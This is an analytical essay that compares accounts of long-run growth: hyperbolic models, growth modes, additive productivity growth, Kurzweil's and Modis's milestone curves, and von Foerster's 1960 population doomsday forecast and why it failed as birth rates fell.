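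Hanson's errors were not independent, which weakens his comparison of average errors of 1.8% and 10%. He reported that the remaining errors were mostly waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. The smaller average error is some evidence for his curve, but we can't use it to calculate how much more probable the data are if he is right. Roodman's own model also has correlated errors in the modern period, when growth falls below its predictions decade after decade.

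Roodman was nevertheless willing to believe that growth had accelerated in episodes, but he wanted a theory of why. Modeling the episodes as a sum of exponentials implies, taken literally, that industry existed in miniature two million years ago and has grown at its own steady rate since. Roodman wanted equations in which the present state of the economy determines when the next burst comes, and said he had seen no simple ones. Garfinkel answered that economists do have models with a single transition. In one kind, a farming sector and an industrial sector coexist, and the industrial sector takes over once technology is good enough.

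### The historians' case for a break

Garfinkel leaned towards a break mainly because of what historians say about the industrial revolution. He could not name a prominent economic historian who saw it as the continuation of an old trend. Before the revolution, nearly all energy came from plants, through food, fodder or firewood, which put a soft limit on what each person could produce until coal removed it. Organised research, widespread education and modern finance also became important around the same time.

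Christiano thought a long list of causes made a sudden change less likely, because separate causes should improve at different times and produce a smooth rise unless something makes them change together. Garfinkel offered the economic historian Robert Allen's account as an example of how they might change together, with each change encouraging the next. Expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and a more literate workforce could develop them.

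The location of the industrial revolution is harder to explain with Kremer's theory. Many of the key inventions came from Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. That is odd if more people produce more ideas. Countries of similar size can also grow at very different rates. South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history. Bad institutions can evidently hold back growth for decades, and something similar may have held back every country before 1700.

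Christiano answered that a difference of a few centuries between Europe and China is small on this timescale. He thought that from the year 1000, Roodman's model could place the industrial revolution 500 to 1,000 years earlier or later by chance alone. That is a fair reply to anyone who says that Britain's lead refutes the hyperbolic account. But the account is also compatible with an industrial revolution in 1200 or 2300, so the actual date of around 1800 is little evidence for it.

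### Nielsen's single curve

Ron Nielsen of Griffith University rejected the idea of a break. In *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained* (2016), he disputed the economist Oded Galor's account of history as a long stagnation followed by a take-off, arguing that both the stagnation and the take-off are illusions. A hyperbolic curve looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upwards, but the same equation holds throughout, so he thought it made no sense to divide the curve into stages with different causes. In his view, the industrial revolution did not change the path of growth.

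His method uses a convenient property of the case *B* = 1. If population *S* grows hyperbolically, its reciprocal falls in a straight line:

1/S = c − kt

where *c* and *k* are constants. A take-off would make the line bend sharply downwards, and Nielsen saw no such bend.

Nielsen is right that rapid modern growth does not by itself prove that anything new happened. But his method of plotting reciprocals is bad at detecting a modern take-off, because it magnifies small numbers. In Kremer's figures, about 98% of the fall in 1/S since 10,000 BCE comes before 1 CE, so the most doubtful data fill most of the graph. Nielsen did examine the later centuries separately, but his constants for world output, fitted to Maddison's data, imply that output became infinite in about 1979.

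His own population estimates also contain breaks. Nielsen (2015) needed three separate curves in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*.

| Period | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | 0.010% a year | 0.252% a year |
| 500–1200 CE | 0.066% | 0.123% |
| 1400–1950 CE | 0.157% | 1.142% |

The first curve would have reached infinity around 100 BCE, but growth instead fell by about three-quarters over the next thousand years. Nielsen treated the gaps as transitions from one hyperbolic path to another, and stressed that none was an escape from stagnation. Even if he is right, the constant *k* fell by more than four-fifths between the first curve and the second. With a change that large, no single law describes the whole record, and his objection to dividing history into stages is much weaker.

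### Growth by constant amounts

A newer paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), studies *total factor productivity*, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The paper finds that productivity grows by a constant amount each year, rather than by the constant percentage economists usually assume. With American productivity in 1947 set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only about 1% sixty years later, when productivity had reached 2.5.

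Jones and colleagues tested whether productivity grows by a constant percentage or a constant amount each year. They forecast ten years ahead from each year since 1890 under both assumptions, using only the productivity figures available at the time. They began by giving constant percentage growth a 90% chance of being the better model. By the end of the data, almost all the probability had shifted to the constant-amount model, whose typical forecast error was about a third smaller. That model also did better in nearly all of the 23 countries they examined. Productivity in Taiwan rose in almost a straight line even during its economic miracle, although the evidence from China was ambiguous.

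The amount added to productivity each year has changed over time. In the United States, it rose from about 0.02 to 0.07 during the 1930s, with productivity in 1890 set to 1. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) extends the record further back, using British income per person before 1930 and American productivity afterwards. It finds no growth before 1650 and three increases in the yearly amount since then. The percentages below follow from its estimates, with productivity in 1930 set to 1.

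| Period | Amount added each year | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.21% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.92% | 0.46% |
| Since 1930 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.83% (2026) |

In the separate-jumps account, the percentage growth rate jumps at each break and then fades. Each peak is higher than the last, so growth still accelerates over the long run, but in bursts.

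The dates of the breaks before 1930 are much less certain than the recent pattern. Philippon estimated early productivity from income alone, using assumptions about working hours and capital that he called "heroic", and he did not formally test the early breaks. The ninefold jump in 1930 also coincides with his switch from British to American data. In American data alone, the amount added to productivity each year rose by a factor of about three and a half.

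Constant yearly gains in productivity do not rule out hyperbolic growth in the past. Jones and colleagues suggest that φ, the exponent for how past ideas affect new ones, is close to zero. In Kremer's model, that value still allows growth to accelerate, as long as extra output leads to a larger population. However, φ = 0 matches constant yearly gains only if research effort is also constant, and research effort rose greatly during the twentieth century. Accounting for that rise would make φ negative and any acceleration weaker. The paper acknowledges that its findings do not solve this puzzle, and that it cannot reject every model in which productivity curves gently upwards.

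### What each shape implies for the next century

| Shape of the past | Growth over the next century |
|---|---|
| One hyperbolic curve | Acceleration resumes and becomes explosive within decades |
| Repeated growth modes | Roughly steady growth, then possibly a sudden jump to doublings in months or less |
| One completed transition | Growth stays near its modern rate or declines |
| Constant amounts with rare breaks | Percentage growth slowly falls unless another break comes |

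Under the last of these, and with the usual allowance for capital, American output per hour would grow by about 1.3% a year now and 0.8% in 2100, though living standards would still rise by a larger amount each year. But the model doesn't predict when the next break will come, and neither of the models that Jones and colleagues compared could have forecast the one in the 1930s.

The case for expecting explosive growth is weakest if past acceleration was a transition that is now complete. Garfinkel found it easy to believe that the industrial revolution was such a transition, but he did not think this made another one unlikely. Growth has jumped twice, and he thought a simple estimate of the probability that it will ever do so again should be above 50%. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, called Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess but conceded that there is no strong reason for growth modes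 to follow a regular pattern.

The estimated chance of a jump in the next century depends on whether one counts past opportunities in years or in doublings of the economy. A reader of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* noticed that much of the dispute came from this choice. If jumps come at random over time, two in 12,000 years suggests a chance of less than 2% per century. Christiano instead expected acceleration to depend on how many times the economy had doubled. Roodman's series contains about 15.5 doublings since 10,000 BCE, or about eight per jump. A century of 3% growth contains 4.3 doublings, which gives a chance of roughly 40%. The OECD's projected 1.3% growth would give fewer than two doublings and a chance of about 20%.

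## Successive technologies and the law of accelerating returns

Treating the next jump as a random event does not explain why a new source of growth should appear when an old one fades. Kurzweil (2001) offered an explanation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, arguing that individual technologies slow down, but successors replace them so reliably that progress as a whole keeps speeding up.

In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an *S-curve*. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as the method reaches its limits. By then another method has begun its own S-curve and takes over. Kurzweil's law is a claim about the *envelope* of these curves, the line that runs along their tops.

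The envelope's growth rate rises only if successive technologies arrive at shorter intervals or bring larger proportional improvements. If each technology ends up 100 times better than the one before, and a new one matures every 20 years, the envelope rises by 26% a year indefinitely, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil expected the growth rate to rise because people use the best tools of one stage to build the next, and because they spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful.

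### Computing since 1890

Kurzweil's main example was computer speed per $1,000. He plotted 49 machines from the whole twentieth century and divided them into five stages: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth stage. He expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits as the likely successor.

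Across the five stages, the doubling time fell from three years (1910–1950) to two (1950–1966) and then to about one. Kurzweil explained this with a small model. Let *W* stand for knowledge of how to build computers and *N* for spending on computing. Computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, and knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing people do, so

dW/dt = c · N · W

where *c* is a constant. The growth rate of knowledge is therefore c · N. With constant spending, computing power per dollar grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and the result is *double-exponential* growth.

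All the acceleration in this model comes from rising spending, which Kurzweil assumes. In Kremer's model, by contrast, growth produces the extra researchers who speed it up. Spending on computers can grow faster than the rest of the economy only until it makes up a large share of total spending. After that, the acceleration depends on the economy itself growing faster.

Double-exponential growth also never reaches infinity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) showed that AI would grow double-exponentially if its growth rate rose only with the logarithm of its level, instead of in proportion to the level as in a hyperbolic model with *B* = 1. Kurzweil accepted that his curve stays finite, and used "the Singularity" to mean a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow.

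He fitted the twentieth-century data with the formula

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

and estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. On this basis he forecast that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

The first date has passed, and the forecast was too high by a factor of at least 200. The fastest consumer graphics cards of 2023 cost more than $1,000 and performed fewer than 10^14 standard-precision calculations a second. Counting the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI narrows the gap but does not close it. The formula reaches the level those cards offered per $1,000 in about 2016, about seven years too early. Growth continued, but the doubling time stopped shrinking. The formula implies a doubling every 12 months by 2017, whereas Kendiukhov, using data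 published that year, put the doubling time of processor performance at 18 months.

Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not be enough to predict economic output. According to Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar rose about 250-trillion-fold during the twentieth century, while world output rose 37-fold in Hanson's series. When a product becomes a million times cheaper, the economy does not become a million times larger, because people still spend most of their money on other things. Kurzweil's curve tracks the performance of only one kind of product, so using it to predict output requires a further argument about how much human work computers can replace.

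Kurzweil made that argument through forecasts about AI. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept the two dates he had long defended. According to the critical essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicts that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it.

### Earlier laws of acceleration

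The American historian Henry Adams projected a succession of ever-shorter stages before Kurzweil did, in a 1909 essay called *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He proposed that the length of each phase of thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so an electric phase would last about 17 years, to 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

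Both dates have passed without anything that fits the description. The rule could not have worked in any case, because its result depends on the unit of time. Adams counted in years, so he took the square root of 300 and got 17 years. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or five years.

Roodman credits the French writer François Meyer with perhaps the first "law of evolutionary acceleration", in 1947. Meyer's evidence from human history was four upswings, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE, which he explained with a loose analogy to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is about 40% as long as the one before. If the pattern continued, the next upswing would come around 2014 and the series would end around 2190. A sympathetic reader could match 2014 to the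 rise of AI or to smartphones, because a pattern based on four dates rules out little.

Transport offers a better test, because speed is measurable. In the 1950s and 1960s, forecasters such as Robert Ayres drew envelope curves through the top speeds of successive vehicles, from horses and trains to jets and rockets. A curve drawn for the US Air Force in 1953 reportedly showed vehicles reaching orbital speed in about four years, and Sputnik reached orbit in 1957. The human speed record rose about 24-fold between the first supersonic flight in 1947 and the first crewed orbit in 1961. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 40,000 km/h in 1969, but nobody has gone much faster since, and airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Had the record kept rising at its 1947–1961 pace, people would have reached the speed of light before 2010.

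Transport had gone through as many successful changes of technology as computing had by 2001, but its speed envelope flattened because going faster became very expensive and few travellers needed to. A run of successors is therefore some evidence that another will come, but the S-curves themselves do not guarantee it.

### Milestones on a straight line

The other half of Kurzweil's case counts events instead of measuring performance. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) lists milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next, on logarithmic axes. The points fall close to a straight line. Two billion years passed between the first life and complex cells, but only 14 between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

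He described this pattern as exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that it is hyperbolic. Korotayev used a list that Kurzweil had borrowed from the physicist Theodore Modis, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. He turned the gaps between milestones into a rate and found that

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

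The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate. It implies about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around 29 CE. Korotayev then fitted the same equation to a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and obtained almost the same result, with a singularity date of 2027.

| Events | Who calculated the date | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's 27 milestones | Korotayev | 2029 |
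| Panov's 20 "biospheric revolutions" | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov's revolutions | Panov | 2004 |
| Stages of "metaevolution" | Sergey Grinchenko | 1981 |
| Breakthroughs in computing | Jürgen Schmidhuber | 2030–2040 |

The last row comes from *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, by the AI researcher Schmidhuber. He observed that the gaps between breakthroughs in computing had roughly halved each time, from the first mechanical calculator in 1623 to Babbage's designs in the 1830s, the first theory and working computers of the 1930s, and the World Wide Web in 1990. If the pattern held, the next breakthrough would come by 2015.

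Korotayev was impressed that his two dates agree with each other and with von Foerster's 2026 for population. But Panov got a date 23 years earlier from nearly the same data, so the agreement depends partly on the method. The close fit is also weak evidence for the date, because early milestones barely constrain it. Moving the singularity by 25 years changes the predicted rate at the start of agriculture, about 11,000 years before 2000, by only 0.2%, so the three or four most recent milestones determine the date almost by themselves.

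The formula predicts about five milestones from 2000 to the end of 2026, found by adding up the rate over that period, each as important as the printing press or the steam engine. Modis, who compiled the list, counts AI as the only one in that period.

Korotayev did not expect the acceleration to continue. He pointed out that population growth left its hyperbolic path in the early 1970s, decades before that path would have reached its singularity, and he read the milestone dates as marking a turn towards slower change. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, an article from the same school of "Big History", also predicts that the trend will break. Both are more cautious than Kurzweil, but they still treat the milestone curve as a record of what happened.

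### How forgetting produces the same line

The line may instead reflect how people remember the past. Suppose one important event happens every 25 years, so history does not accelerate. Someone listing these events remembers recent ones better than old ones, and includes only one event for each doubling of time before the present. The table shows the lists that two such people would make, one in 1000 CE and the other in 2000 CE.

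| Age of event | Date, for a list made in 1000 | Date, for a list made in 2000 | Years to next event on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 years | 7000 BCE | 6000 BCE | 4,000 |
| 4,000 years | 3000 BCE | 2000 BCE | 2,000 |
| 2,000 years | 1000 BCE | 1 CE | 1,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1 CE | 1000 CE | 500 |
| 500 years | 500 CE | 1500 CE | 250 |
| 250 years | 750 CE | 1750 CE | 125 |

Each list includes one of the 160 events that happened between 8,000 and 4,000 years before it was made, and one of the five that happened between 250 and 125 years before. The gap between each listed event and the next is always half the event's age, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the pattern continues, the gaps reach zero in the year the list was made. The first author would conclude that history was ending in 1000, and the second that it was ending in 2000.

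Korotayev's formula has almost exactly this form. Its numerator of 2.054 means that the gap to the next milestone is just under half the time left before 2029. His date falls 29 years after the list's reference year of 2000 because the curve has to fit the last two gaps in the list, which are 50 and 45 years.

Schmidhuber raised this possibility himself. He ends the abstract that announces the convergence of history by asking whether this convergence is a by-product of how people allocate memory to past events. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he suggested a general rule that equal amounts of memory go to exponentially longer stretches of the past, both in individuals and in history books. He thought this might be why there have always been many prophets who say the end is near.

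If he is right, the newest entry on any such list should date from shortly before the list was published. Adams, writing in 1909, started his electric phase in 1900. Panov's 2005 list ended with the fall of communism in 1991. Modis ended his 2002 list with the internet in 1995 and his 2025 list with AI in 2023. Real acceleration would also produce recent entries, but it would not explain why Adams found one in 1900.

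Population and output still provide evidence that history accelerated. Both grew far faster after 1800 than before, and those figures do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Kurzweil's chart adds little to this evidence, because it would show a straight line with or without acceleration.

### Do many lists make it more reliable?

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had picked the events to suit his case. He combined 15 lists from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with more scatter. He wrote that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events".

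Korotayev strengthened this reply by pointing out that Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and that their reference lists have no items in common. Modis relied on Western sources in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists. Their lists of milestones also differ a great deal, and only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both.

Kurzweil's 15 lists are not fully independent, since two of them are by Modis, who built his from 11 of the others. The bigger problem is that combining lists removes only errors that differ between authors. If one author overrates flowering plants and another overrates stone tools, the mistakes tend to cancel out. But all the authors lived in the late twentieth century and knew much more about recent centuries than about distant ones, and combining their lists does not remove a bias they share. The differences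 between Modis's and Panov's lists support the memory explanation, because if two people choose mostly different events and still get the same curve, the spacing may come from how people choose events rather than from the events themselves.

A better test would count inventions by a rule that does not depend on anyone's memory. Patents come closest, although changes in law and business also affect how many people file. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) found that the number of US patents has grown exponentially, not hyperbolically, since the late nineteenth century. The number of distinct technology codes in those patents grew only linearly until about 1980.

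### Modis's case against a singularity

Kurzweil relied on Modis's milestones, but Modis rejected his conclusion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that natural growth is never exponential for long because it follows a *logistic* curve. This is the simplest kind of S-curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the amount already grown and to the amount left before the ceiling. Early on, a logistic curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. When growth has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds the logistic curve by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the difference is 15%, which Modis took as the point where most people would notice it.

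Kurzweil had already conceded that single technologies level off. Modis answered that the overall curve formed by successive technologies also levels off, because a chain of small S-curves usually forms part of a larger one. He also argued that a process has little effect on society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling. Since computing and the internet were already changing society, he concluded that they could grow at most about 14-fold more.

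This last step is unconvincing. Computers were already changing business in the 1960s, and their power per dollar has since grown by far more than a factor of 14. S-curves fitted before the halfway point often put the ceiling too low, while fitted exponentials have no ceiling. Some of Modis's own forecasts failed because they put the ceiling too low. He expected internet use to stop at 72% of Americans and, outside the United States and the European Union, to reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years, though he allowed for a later wave. More than nine in ten Americans and over two-thirds of the world's people are now online. He also expected US economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but output grew by 2–3% in most years of the following decade.

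Modis has a better record with milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) noted that an exponential trend in his data had implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His logistic curve put the next one around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) judged that it had arrived in 2023, with AI, about ten years before the logistic date and 15 years after the first exponential one.

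The 2025 paper also claims that complexity is peaking now, with the next milestone due around 2050–2052. Modis assumed that all major milestones are equally important and defined importance as added complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. He calculated it for 13 of his 14 milestones, since nobody knows how long the gap after AI will be. His fitted curve peaks at position 13.75, beyond the last of those 13 points, so the data contain no decline and the downturn comes from the logistic form he chose.

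The new list also shows how hard it is to find independent sources. One of its four main sets of milestones came from ChatGPT, whose training data includes the same kinds of books and articles that other lists draw on.

### Milestones and population are different curves

Korotayev treated the milestone curve and von Foerster's population curve as two aspects of one process, partly because both follow the formula C/(t* − t), where *C* is a constant and *t** is the singularity date. Bellina and colleagues call this a mistake. The formula gives the number of people but the number of milestones *per year*, and the total number of milestones grows much more slowly than the population. Between 1,000 years and 10 years before the singularity date, the population rises 100-fold, while the total number of milestones rises by only nine or ten.

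Bellina and colleagues derive the two curves from different versions of one theory, in which new things arise by combining existing ones. For milestones, they allow combinations of any size, with larger ones less likely to succeed. If there have been *M* milestones so far, the rate of new ones is proportional to

(1 + α)^M

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how readily things combine. They estimate α at 0.67 for Modis's list, so each milestone raises the rate of new ones by 67%. This produces a rate that grows hyperbolically. For population they allow only pairs, which makes the number of people added each year proportional to the square of the population.

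The paper is right that the two curves differ, but its explanations are weak. It justifies using pairs on the grounds that reproduction takes two people. But doubling a population gives four times as many possible couples and only about twice as many actual ones, so births should double, not quadruple. It is also hard to see how milestones such as the Milky Way and the first flowering plants could combine to produce anything. The paper is more useful on singularity dates. The theory in its original form advances in discrete steps, so, like other stepwise models, it never reaches infinity. The singularity date therefore does not indicate when real limits will slow growth.

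Korotayev had noticed the difference between the curves and proposed a link. He cited calculations by Alexey Fomin that population grew about 2.8-fold between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by a similar factor. The number of revolutions per year would then be proportional to population. If every revolution improves technology by the same percentage, this is Kremer's assumption that each person has the same chance of inventing something.

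The link is plausible for the human part of the record, though every doubt about the population figures and the choice of events applies to it too. It cannot explain the part before humans. Modis's line begins ten billion years ago and keeps the same slope through the first cells, the dinosaurs and the steam engine, although for nearly all of that time there were no people to invent anything. A feedback between people and ideas should have changed the slope when people appeared, whereas forgetting the past in proportion to its age would keep the slope constant.

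## The 1960 doomsday forecast and the fall in birth rates

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to a United Nations figure cited in DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The forecast failed mainly because birth rates fell. Anyone who still argues from long-run growth has to explain why that failure does not invalidate the rest of the argument.

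### The formula and the date

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and attract predators. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ because they communicate and can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may cope better than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population *N*:

growth rate of N = c · N^(1/k)

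Here *c* and *k* are constants to estimate from the data. This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale exponent *B* of 1/k.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, out of encyclopedias, almanacs and official yearbooks. They dropped any that they suspected of copying another. Least squares then gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.990

With k = 0.990, *B* is about 1.01, close to what Kremer later found. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%.

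*Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* gives its date an error of 5.5 years either way, or a range from 2021 to 2032. Naming a day was therefore a joke. The estimate of 2026.87 does fall on 13 November, but the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that this was also von Foerster's birthday. Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes that the equation will hold right up to the predicted date.

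The paper also includes a test of the curve on earlier data. With the evidence of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Most of this improvement comes from the date getting closer. Charlemagne's and Elizabeth's errors are each about a quarter of the time then remaining, and Napoleon's is about a seventh.

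Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect an infinite population. They proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady, as a thermostat holds temperature. This meant cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or slightly more than two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, and listed laws and heavy taxes on large families among the methods people had suggested.

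The world's birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to bdnews24.com (2026), in *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, comes close to saying that von Foerster and his coauthors foresaw this outcome. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes the equation as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act. Rocha thinks it was also meant to show that past data cannot be used to predict a system that regulates itself. Rocha complained that Birchenall's review of the forecast, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, published in *Science* earlier in 2026, missed the joke.

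The paper supports this reading only in part. It calls for control and warns that the gap between births and deaths was widening every minute, but it gives no reason to think that couples would choose smaller families on their own. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for that choice. Von Foerster and his coauthors were about right on the size of the necessary change but did not foresee how most of it would happen.

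### Ahead of the curve, then far behind

The forecast caused a sensation, as MacEachern (2026) recalls in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, and it held up well for three decades. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two later checks published in *Science*, James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). Population was indeed ahead of the formula's prediction in 1987. The table compares the formula with the years in which population reached each billion, taken from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001). The last row uses a World Bank figure from Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

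| Year | Formula | Actual | Annual growth since previous row: formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion | – | – |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion | 8.6% | 1.2% |

MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993, which is when the curve overtook the real population. But the equation's main prediction, that growth would keep speeding up, had failed about twenty years earlier. Population had started above the curve and grown faster than it in the 1960s, so it stayed above the curve until the 1990s even though its growth had slowed.

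Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the curve had population doubling every six months by the end of 2025. That could not have happened, whatever families chose. In the early 1950s, about 37 babies were born each year for every 1,000 people, so population could not have grown faster than 3.7% a year even if nobody had died. The formula's growth rate, 0.99 divided by the years remaining, passes 3.7% in 2000, so the curve would have failed by then at the latest unless birth rates had risen.

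### Two attempts to update the forecast

Johansen and Sornette, the physicists whose remark about singularities Roodman quoted, used four more decades of data and found that population and the world economy both pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth had by then already peaked, at 2.1% a year in 1970. They argued that real limits should slow growth before it reaches a singularity, and that the peak showed the world had already entered the transition to a new regime.

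The agreement between population and the economy is weaker than it seems. The population test fits a hyperbolic curve to the number of people, while the output test fits one to the *logarithm* of GWP, which implies much faster growth. In Kremer's theory, output and population rise together, so two such different curves cannot both describe his feedback, even if they end in the same year.

The date is also uncertain. Curves ending in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration in population, and when Johansen and Sornette estimated the date by fitting a simple curve to the data, they got 2078. To narrow it down, they added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches. The extra terms improve the fit, but they also let the curve more easily fit noise in the data.

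Their reading of the 1970 peak is hard to test, because they counted the slowdown as the start of the transition, and continued acceleration would also have supported the singularity. Since the forecast allows the break to come 80 years early, it is of little use for predicting when the break will come.

Yakovenko, also a physicist, split population data up to 2023 into stages. Population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, at about 0.04% a year. Growth then accelerated slightly, on a path that would have taken population to infinity in 3130. Around 1700, population switched to a much steeper path that would reach infinity in 2030. By Yakovenko's equations, annual growth was 0.09% just before the switch and 0.39% just after it.

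If this is right, the single curve that von Foerster fitted to two millennia describes only the last three centuries. This is also consistent with Garfinkel's finding that the evidence for hyperbolic growth is weak before about 1750. Yakovenko attributed the switch to fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide and population rose in proportion from 1700 to 2000. But many other things rose alongside population in those centuries, so the correlation is weak evidence about the cause.

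To describe the slowdown since 2000, Yakovenko changed the hyperbolic formula so that it peaks instead of reaching infinity:

N = 2.63 × 10^11 / √((2030 − year)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32 makes little difference and the curve is almost hyperbolic. In 2030, it limits the population to a peak of 8.2 billion. The UN's count is already higher. The World Bank series that Yakovenko used is slightly lower, but population is still growing by about 70 million a year, so that series should soon pass the predicted peak too.

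The formula is also symmetrical, so it requires population to fall as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The data before 2023 show no such decline. In 2024 the UN projected that population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

### Why birth rates fell

The *demographic transition* is the fall in death rates and then in birth rates as societies grow richer. A country with 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every 1,000 people grows by 0.2% a year. If better food, sanitation and medicine cut deaths to 15 while births stay at 40, growth rises to 2.5%. If births then fall to 17, growth drops back to 0.2%.

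By 1960, death rates in much of the world had dropped quickly but birth rates were still high, so population was growing faster than ever before. In Kremer's model, population grows because new ideas allow the same land to feed more people. Much of the growth between 1900 and 1970 came instead from falling death rates, often in countries that had not become much richer. Vaccines and clean water are ideas too, but they can produce such a surge only once, because death rates cannot fall below zero. The steepest and best-measured stretch of the population curve is therefore poor evidence for a feedback that could have kept accelerating growth.

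The UN estimated world fertility at 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the UN's current figure is 2.2, close to the level of about 2.1 at which each generation replaces itself. Population continues to grow for now because earlier, larger generations are still having children.

Researchers disagree about why people began to have fewer children. When more children survive, parents need fewer births to have the family size they want. That cannot be the whole explanation, since French birth rates began to fall around the end of the eighteenth century, when many children still died young. Galor and other economists emphasise schooling. As technology advances, education pays better, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Rising wages for women also reduce births, because families give up more income when women spend time raising children.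 Contraception and changing ideas about family size matter too, particularly in poor countries. In Bangladesh, births per woman fell from nearly seven in the 1970s to about two, and most of that fall happened at incomes below those of Victorian Britain.

Which explanation is right affects how the growth model should treat the transition. If Galor is right, fast technical progress lowers fertility, so hyperbolic population growth brings about its own end. If contraception and social norms were the main causes of the fall in fertility, that growth could have ended much earlier or later than it did.

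### How the fall breaks the feedback

Growth accelerates if λ exceeds (1−φ)(1−*a*), where *a* is the share of production due to inputs that grow when output grows. In a Malthusian economy, extra output brings extra workers as well as extra tools, so *a* is the share of all inputs except land, between two-thirds and nine-tenths. Once extra output stops bringing extra people, only capital still grows with output, and *a* falls to capital's share of about one-third. The table gives the resulting *B* for λ = 1.

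| φ | People and capital respond (a = 0.9) | Only capital responds (a = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant absolute gains) | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 0.80 | −0.33 |
| −2.1 (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.69 | −1.07 |
| −3.0 (Roodman's recalculation) | 0.60 | −1.67 |

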